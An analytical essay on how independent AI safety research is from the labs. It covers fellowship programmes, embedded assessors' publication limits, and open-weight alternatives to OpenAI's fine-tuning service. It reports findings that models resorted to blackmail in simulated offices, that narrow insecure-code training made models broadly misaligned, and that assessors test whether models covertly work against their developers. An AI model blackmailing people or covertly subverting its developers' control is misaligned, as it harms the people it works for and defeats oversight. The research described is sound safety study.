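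Mentors at Anthropic pitch ideas to the fellows, who pick one and develop it with the mentor's help. The projects have to fit Anthropic's overall research priorities. A question that no mentor wants to pitch is therefore unlikely to become a project, which can affect what the field learns even if nobody suppresses a finding.

The programme aims to publish its results, and more than 65% of fellows have published work from it. Some of the remaining third or so may still be writing, and some projects fail, so the gap is not evidence that papers were suppressed. In one published project, fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated offices and found that models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail. A company that wanted only flattering results would probably not have supported that study.

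More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work at Anthropic full time. The prospect of a job there may be the strongest secondary interest in the programme, since it is worth far more to most fellows than computing time. It could discourage them from criticising Anthropic, but it could also motivate them to impress its staff with good work. Both effects may occur in the same person, and they cannot be distinguished from the hiring figure alone.

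A fellow's independence depends on which model they study as well as who funds them. A fellow who studies Claude under the direction of Anthropic staff is not independent of its maker, but would be independent of Alibaba when studying Qwen. The work on subliminal learning, which Anthropic lists among its fellows' projects, mostly used OpenAI's models. Anthropic, the mentors' employer, competed with OpenAI, so any pressure would have been to find faults.

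OpenAI announced a similar programme in April 2026. Its first fellows started on September 14 and will finish on February 5, 2027. The programme's priority areas include safety evaluation, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows work closely with OpenAI mentors and receive a monthly stipend and API credits, but they have no access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper or a dataset.

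Applications closed on May 3, four days before OpenAI told developers that it was winding down fine-tuning. Applicants who planned to fine-tune GPT-4.1 therefore could not have known that the service would close to new customers before they started.

Neither company says in its announcement who makes the final decision on publication. Anthropic aims for public outputs and OpenAI requires a substantial one, which suggests that papers will normally appear, but neither policy gives researchers the right to publish over a mentor's objection. A short clause guaranteeing this right after a fixed comment period would address much of the concern and place little burden on the companies.

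### What embedded assessors may publish

Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work on a company's premises and see material that customers never do. They have far better access than anyone had through hosted fine-tuning, but they give up some control over what they publish. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, though often under restrictive terms. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside groups had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

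Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that the company cannot veto METR's reports. But it can require redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also notes.

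METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

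Readers therefore know that something is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main estimate as Anthropic improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. To narrow that range, an outsider would need the evidence that Anthropic removed.

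*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR's report compared Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was not yet accelerating its research by a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR published this criticism even though Anthropic had a right to redact.

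OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements on November 16 with four assessors: METR, the AI safety group Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and the interpretability company Goodfire. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. The terms vary, and some assessors have released more detail than others.

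| Assessor and company | Subject | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Confidential information; remarks by employees that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently |
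| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own alignment tests work | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Confidential information |

According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI explicitly bars the company from redacting something simply because it is unfavourable. The rule is useful but hard to enforce from outside, since an embarrassing fact about a secret system is usually also confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly the limits on its work as essential to the agreement. For example, if OpenAI refuses to confirm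 what an employee told the assessors, the assessors can report the refusal.

Apollo has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing their own goals. Its six staff will now spend four months assessing, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control. The earlier work makes them better qualified but also gives them an interest in the continuing partnership's success.

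*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. The most serious restriction in the agreement is that Transluce cannot publish results about any internal-only model, so the public may learn least about the models it has no other way to examine. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

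OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part in the assessment, and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable because the staff will handle secret material, but it means that OpenAI, the subject of the assessment, helps decide who is impartial enough to carry it out.

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover its computing costs. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens. METR acknowledges on its website that several companies it has assessed have also given it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Refusing payment therefore removes one secondary interest, but evaluators still have an interest in being invited back.

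Goodfire's assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, though Goodfire may become a takeover target again.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts company staff. Constellation hosted the emergent misalignment team too, and OpenAI's fellows can work there. A financial auditor would have to avoid many such ties, but in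 a field this small, a rule that strict might leave few people competent to do the work.

OpenAI's critics focused on access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have access like that of employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on its approved list.

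That reply gives assessors a reason to be agreeable. Transluce's agreement covers a pilot, which both sides intend to follow with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. The staff who write the first report will know that OpenAI has yet to decide how much they will see during the second assessment. Agreeing on the later terms before the first report is due would remove that pressure. Charnock and colleagues mention a published standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Companies that adopted it for every assessor would have less room to reward the friendlier ones.

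## How far open-weight models and other services can replace closed ones

A research group that moves its experiment to a downloaded model no longer needs permission from a provider and has less reason to worry about displeasing one. Whether the group can still get its result depends on its research question.

A substitute is a model or service that a group can afford and can use to answer the same research question. A study of how training generalises may need a strong model but rarely a specific one, while a study of how a company's product behaves needs that product.

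Many papers make both general claims about language models and specific claims about one closed model. "Emergent Misalignment" reported that narrow training can make a language model broadly misaligned, and that GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to eight chosen questions 20% of the time. Experiments on an open-weight model can support or weaken the first claim but can't test the second.

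Switching grader models can change a study's scores, even though graders seem easy to replace. Schreiber and Goldstein had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade answers for alignment from zero to ten, then had GPT-4.1 mini grade 100 of the same answers as a check. The two models' grades differed by 2.27 points on average, and their rank correlation was 0.60. A group that loses GPT-4o as its grader in January can therefore expect different scores from the replacement.

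### What each option leaves in other hands

The alternatives to OpenAI's service differ in how much they leave under somebody else's control.

| Option | What others still control | What the group can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Another company's closed model | Weights, training service, prices and rules | Its data and the answers it saved |
| Hosted fine-tuning of an open-weight model | Training service, prices and list of models | The base model and, on some services, the trained add-on |
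| Rented processors | Price and supply of processors | Everything, including the training program |
| University or public computing | Who gets time, and how much | Everything |

Switching to another closed model only changes which company a research group depends on. Researchers may also overlook other closed models they could use. Schreiber and Goldstein said GPT-4o was the only closed model they tested because Google and Anthropic offered no fine-tuning. But Google Cloud's documentation listed several Gemini models that could be fine-tuned, and another group had already found an early form of emergent misalignment in one of them.

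Rented processors give a group the most freedom, and for small models they are very cheap. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) estimates that training a model with eight billion weights on a rented processor costs about $0.09 per million tokens, so one pass over the insecure-code examples would cost about 17 cents. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out processors and so has an interest in the comparison. Huynh also concedes that renting is cheaper only if the processor is busy at least 40% to 50% of the time. A group that runs a short job and then spends two days reading the answers is unlikely to keep it that busy.

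Public computing is the least commercial option. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* mentions the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a European counterpart, which let researchers examine the internal states of widely used open-weight models for free. OpenAI's customers could never examine the internal states of the models they used.

Governments can also fund the models themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Outsiders can use the data and code to study how pretraining affects later behaviour, which they couldn't do with the weights alone. Releases this complete are rare. None of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla compared included the training-data information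 that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### How Tinker works

Hosted fine-tuning of open-weight models is the closest replacement for the fine-tuning service OpenAI sold. Binder and colleagues used Fireworks' hosted service to fine-tune Llama in 2024. In October 2025, Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service that gives researchers more control over training. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that its early users included Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

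OpenAI's customers uploaded a file and waited for a finished model, whereas Tinker's customers write the training loop themselves. The training loop is the program that decides what the model trains on at each step. Thinking Machines runs the model. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the company handles scheduling, processor allocation, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model.

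The user chooses a model and then runs a program, which can be on a laptop, that repeatedly makes two requests. The first sends a batch of examples, and the company's processors run the model on them and calculate how each trainable number should change. The second applies the changes. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Cookbook* calls these requests "forward_backward" and "optim_step". Between steps, the program can save the model or send it prompts.

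The same parts allow reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's self-serve customers lost in October 2026, and the researcher can write any grading method.

Control over the training loop also lets researchers watch a behaviour develop. Schreiber and Goldstein wanted to test GPT-4o partway through training, so they split their dataset and trained on one piece at a time. Small pieces produced no measurable change, and large ones took the model past the point they were looking for. With open-weight models, they could save a copy of the model every five steps.

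Tinker doesn't train all of a model's weights. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method of training a small add-on that mattered so much in the work on subliminal learning. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the trained model uses

W′ = W + (α / r) B A,

where B and A are two much thinner tables that training adjusts, r is the rank, which sets how thin they are, and α is a fixed scaling factor. W itself never changes. In a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training would adjust about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA at rank 32, Tinker's default, adjusts 262,144, or less than 2% as many. Because W is the same for everyone, the company can keep one copy of a model in memory and serve many customers from it, each with their own add-on.

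That saving has a scientific drawback. Huynh cites research by Thinking Machines, later reproduced by Hugging Face staff, showing that LoRA performs as well as full training if the add-on covers every layer and is large enough for the dataset. But two methods that perform equally well on the trained task may still have different side effects, which alignment researchers often study. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning between Qwen models disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tinker users can vary the add-on's rank, which OpenAI did not allow, but they must rent processors to test full training.

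### What Tinker costs and whom it funds

The table below uses the November 2026 prices in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* and the earlier estimate of 1.8 million tokens for one pass over the insecure-code data. The last column covers the fifteen jobs in the earlier example.

| Model | Weights | Price per million training tokens | One job | Fifteen jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | $0.44 | $0.79 | $12 |
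| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | $0.74 | $1.33 | $20 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | $5.61 | $10.10 | $151 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | $6.60 | $11.88 | $178 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $32.00 | $57.60 | $864 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, August 2024) | Not published | $25.00 | $45.00 | $675 |

Training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model on the list, therefore costs only slightly more than training GPT-4o did in 2024. Testing it costs more than one would expect from the price list, because it always writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the user pays for those tokens too. This reasoning also makes it an imperfect substitute for GPT-4o, which answered directly.

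About a month after launching *Tinker*, Thinking Machines announced grants of credits, starting at $5,000 for research and set at $250 per student for teaching. In 2026 the company added a programme for safety research on open-weight models, with up to $50,000 in credits per grant. A grant of the full amount would pay for the fifteen jobs on Kimi K3.1 Pro 57 times, not counting the cost of testing.

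Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* suggests studying when narrow harmful training leads to broad changes in behaviour, and whether ordinary fine-tuning could cause this by accident. It also suggests studying when reward hacking appears and whether early signs can predict it. Researchers used to study similar questions through OpenAI's service.

The grants create a conflict of interest. Thinking Machines releases its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and several suggested topics concern whether such models can be made safe to release. A finding that they can't would be unwelcome to the company. But the company has less power over a grant holder than OpenAI had over its customers, because the grant holder can finish the experiment elsewhere.

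### If the service closes

Tinker's customers can download the weights they train and use them outside the service. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how, and older instructions show that downloads were already possible in December 2025. The trained weights are an add-on to the base model and usually take up some tens of megabytes, small enough to email or attach to a paper. Anyone who also has the base model can combine the two, then ask the resulting model new questions or examine its activations.

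Moving the training itself takes more work. Huynh points out that code written for Tinker's API won't run on other systems, so a group would have to rewrite its training loop. That might take a few days, but the group would keep the model.

Tinker also retires models. In April 2026 it offered all twelve of the open-weight models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested in a paper published that May. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* lists nine of them as retired on June 12 and a tenth, DeepSeek-V3.1, as scheduled for retirement on October 23. After that, only OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models would remain. Neither had shown emergent misalignment, so researchers would no longer be able to repeat the paper's main positive results on Tinker.

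The company recommends a replacement for each retired model and advises customers to avoid "hard dependencies on any specific model". This is sensible advice for a business, but it doesn't help someone check a published claim about Qwen3-235B, because a newer Qwen model is a different test subject.

But the weights of all twelve models are still available. The smaller ones fit on a single rented processor. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights, so at two bytes each it needs three eight-processor machines, which cost $72 an hour at the rental rate assumed earlier. The experiment can therefore still be repeated on these models, though less conveniently since June. Repeating it on GPT-4o will be impossible after January 2027.

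Other hosts can drop a model just as quickly. Thinking Machines released Inkling in July 2026, and the hosting company Doubleword stopped serving it on October 30, according to Doubleword's *Inkling*. Customers could still use the model on Tinker or download it.

In Emerson's terms, moving to Tinker reduces a group's dependence by improving its alternatives, even though Tinker has as much discretion as the old provider. For example, Huynh reports that in July 2026 Tinker raised its prices by about 10% for training and about 50% for generating answers. A customer who objected could take the same model elsewhere.

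The alternatives are weakest for the largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 5,600 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so holding it in memory takes nine eight-processor machines, which cost $216 an hour. Training all of its weights at once would take about seventy machines and cost $1,680 an hour. A small group that studies this model therefore needs a hosting company almost as much as it once needed OpenAI, although it can choose among hosts, and any host can start offering the model.

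Open weights can also come with conditions. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to Inkling's weights and any modified version of them, wherever they run. The company cannot take back a downloaded copy, but a researcher who plans to train Inkling to misbehave would need to check whether the policy allows it.

### The gap in ability

An open-weight model is a poor substitute for a closed one if the behaviour being studied appears only in stronger models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He took an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and looked for the first date a publicly available closed model scored at least as high.

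On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

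Other measurements give a larger gap.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, on a combined index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026, on its own combined index | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task that models can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity tests | 6 to 7 months |
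| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The figures from the research group Epoch AI and from Mozilla agree closely. Mozilla used METR's data on how long a task, in human working time, a model can finish half the time. For closed models, that length doubles about every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can manage tasks

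2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. Someone who studies how agents behave during a full day's work may notice that difference, while someone who asks a model eight short questions probably won't.

Barry shows in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap between open-weight and closed models depends on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a wider gap where the questions were private. Developers of open models may tune them more closely to well-known tests, or answers to public questions may have leaked into their training data. Either way, a combined public index may make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are.

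All these comparisons also leave out the stronger models that companies have not released. Raschka notes that private models may have reached the same scores earlier. Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap between open-weight and unreleased models, and that gap matters most for research on risks that appear first inside the companies.

For fine-tuning research, though, the relevant comparison is with the closed models that outsiders can train, which excludes the best one on sale. OpenAI's strongest tunable model, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, while the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a Claude model from 2026. Leaving OpenAI's service for open weights meant working with a less capable model in 2024, but a more capable one by late 2026.

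A lag of three or four months also matters less to research than to business, since a paper can easily take a year to publish. If a safety problem comes with general ability, outsiders can expect to find it in an open-weight model within months. But if it comes from one company's way of training, it may never appear in anyone else's model, however capable.

### The same experiment on closed and open models

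The most direct test of whether results carry over is to run the same experiment on both kinds of model. Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest such test so far. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o and of each of twelve open-weight models on insecure code, and another version on secure code for comparison. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Schreiber and Goldstein measured the effect as the difference between the two versions' alignment scores, which excludes any damage that fine-tuning does regardless of the data.

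The effect was strongest in an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with a difference of 3.74 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.38 for GPT-4o and about 1.1 for Qwen3-235B. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were the only two of the twelve models to show the effect with both random seeds. Three others showed it with only one seed.

The effect grew with model size. Across the 13 models, size and severity had a correlation of r = 0.67, so size accounts for about 45% of the variation. Schreiber and Goldstein caution that the two strongest cases, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, could be responsible for this correlation. They also relied on an outside estimate of 200 billion weights for GPT-4o, because OpenAI doesn't publish its size. Size alone can't be enough to produce the effect, since the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is the same size as the chat version but showed the effect with only one seed.

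After training on reckless medical advice instead of the code, all twelve open-weight models became misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. That result is less surprising, because many of the test sentences are about safety and harm, a subject close to the training data. But a group limited to small open models would have reached opposite conclusions from the two datasets.

The table compares other findings from hosted fine-tuning with what happened on open weights.

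| Finding | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning "A is B" does not teach "B is A" | GPT-3 | Also in Llama-1 |
| A model predicts its own behaviour better than another model can | GPT-4, GPT-4o | Also in Llama 3.1 70B |
| Number sequences pass on a preference | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Also in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the training method |
| Insecure code causes broad misalignment | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Consistent in 2 of 12 |
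| Bad medical advice causes broad misalignment | GPT-4.1 | In all 12 |

Most of these findings carried over, which is encouraging for anyone who has lost access to OpenAI's service. But the list probably makes transfer look easier than it is, because a group that finds something in GPT-4o but not in one small Qwen model may leave out the failure, or try other models until one shows it.

An effect can carry over from one model to another even when its explanation does not. Tan and colleagues, whose 2025 study Schreiber and Goldstein discuss, changed the training data of GPT-4.1 mini to stop bad behaviour from spreading, which cut misaligned answers from about 20% to about 3%. Certain prompts could still bring the misalignment back. Since the same prompts had almost no effect on a comparison model, the bad training seemed to have left something hidden in GPT-4.1 mini.

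Schreiber and Goldstein tried similar prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1 after training it only on secure code. The model gave misaligned answers 36% of the time when told to be evil, and at least 60% of the time under prompts that mentioned code. So in DeepSeek, such prompts can produce misalignment even when there is no bad training to uncover. The two groups used different tests, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the reasoning that worked for GPT-4.1 mini needs to be checked on each new model.

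A positive result on an open-weight model is stronger evidence than a negative one. An effect that appears in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek is probably a general feature of how such models learn, but its absence from a model with eight billion parameters is only weak evidence about models the size of GPT-4o. Agreement between open models is also less independent than it looks, because developers train models on each other's output. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final training of the company's model, Inkling, used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other models.

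### When a study needs the closed model

Some researchers would avoid closed models wherever possible. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, published in March 2026, argues that closed models support few scientific inferences.

Providers change their models, sometimes without notice. In one comparison, versions of the same OpenAI model released three months apart in 2023 differed by as much as 60% in accuracy at recognising prime numbers. Outsiders also can't tell which part of a service produced an answer, because the provider may add hidden instructions, filters or a search tool to the model. The service usually returns only text, but many tests require the probability the model assigned to each alternative.

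The paper therefore accepts closed models for existence proofs, which show that some system can do a thing, and for producing answers that people can check, such as mathematical proofs. It describes them as usable in principle for evaluating or comparing models, but only if providers fixed these problems, and as of no use for explaining what happens inside a model. It makes an exception for research on products that people use, because a study of how ChatGPT affects its users has to use ChatGPT.

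The argument is strong against a paper that ranks GPT and Claude by prompting both, but weaker against the best hosted fine-tuning experiments. When a group trains one copy of a GPT-4o snapshot on secure code and another on insecure code, any hidden instructions or filters apply to both copies. The difference between them should then come from the training data, even though nobody outside OpenAI knows what else is in the system. The insecure-code study was also an existence proof, since it showed that narrow training can have this effect in at least one widely used model. The argument still applies to the exact rate of 20% and to explanations of why GPT-4o and Qwen differ.

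Hosted open-weight models share some weaknesses with closed ones. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* acknowledges that hardware, software versions and compression of the weights can change a model's answers. A host that compresses a model to save money serves a slightly different model from the published one. Researchers can check for this by running the original weights themselves, if they can afford the machines.

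### Commitments that would limit a provider's discretion

When no other model can replace a closed one, its provider could still commit to keeping it available. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* calls for access to exact versions, continued access to old ones for a reasonable period, and assurance that the provider will honor these commitments, and states that no known company offers all three. A guarantee that researchers could use and train a model for two years after its retirement would cover most attempts to repeat a published experiment. At the earlier estimate for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, loading it for one week each quarter would cost roughly $64,000 over the two years, and the company would give up capacity it could sell. Releasing the weights of retired models would cost far less and end dependence on the provider for those models,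 but it would be irreversible. Competitors could study the design, and anyone could remove the safeguards. The loss of safeguards is a weak objection for GPT-4o, because much stronger models are already free to download, so commercial secrecy is probably the larger obstacle. A provider unwilling to publish the weights could deposit them with a public computing facility, where approved researchers could train and inspect the models without taking copies. Somebody would have to pay for the machines and guard the weights, and researchers would still need permission, though from an institution that has no product of its own to protect.
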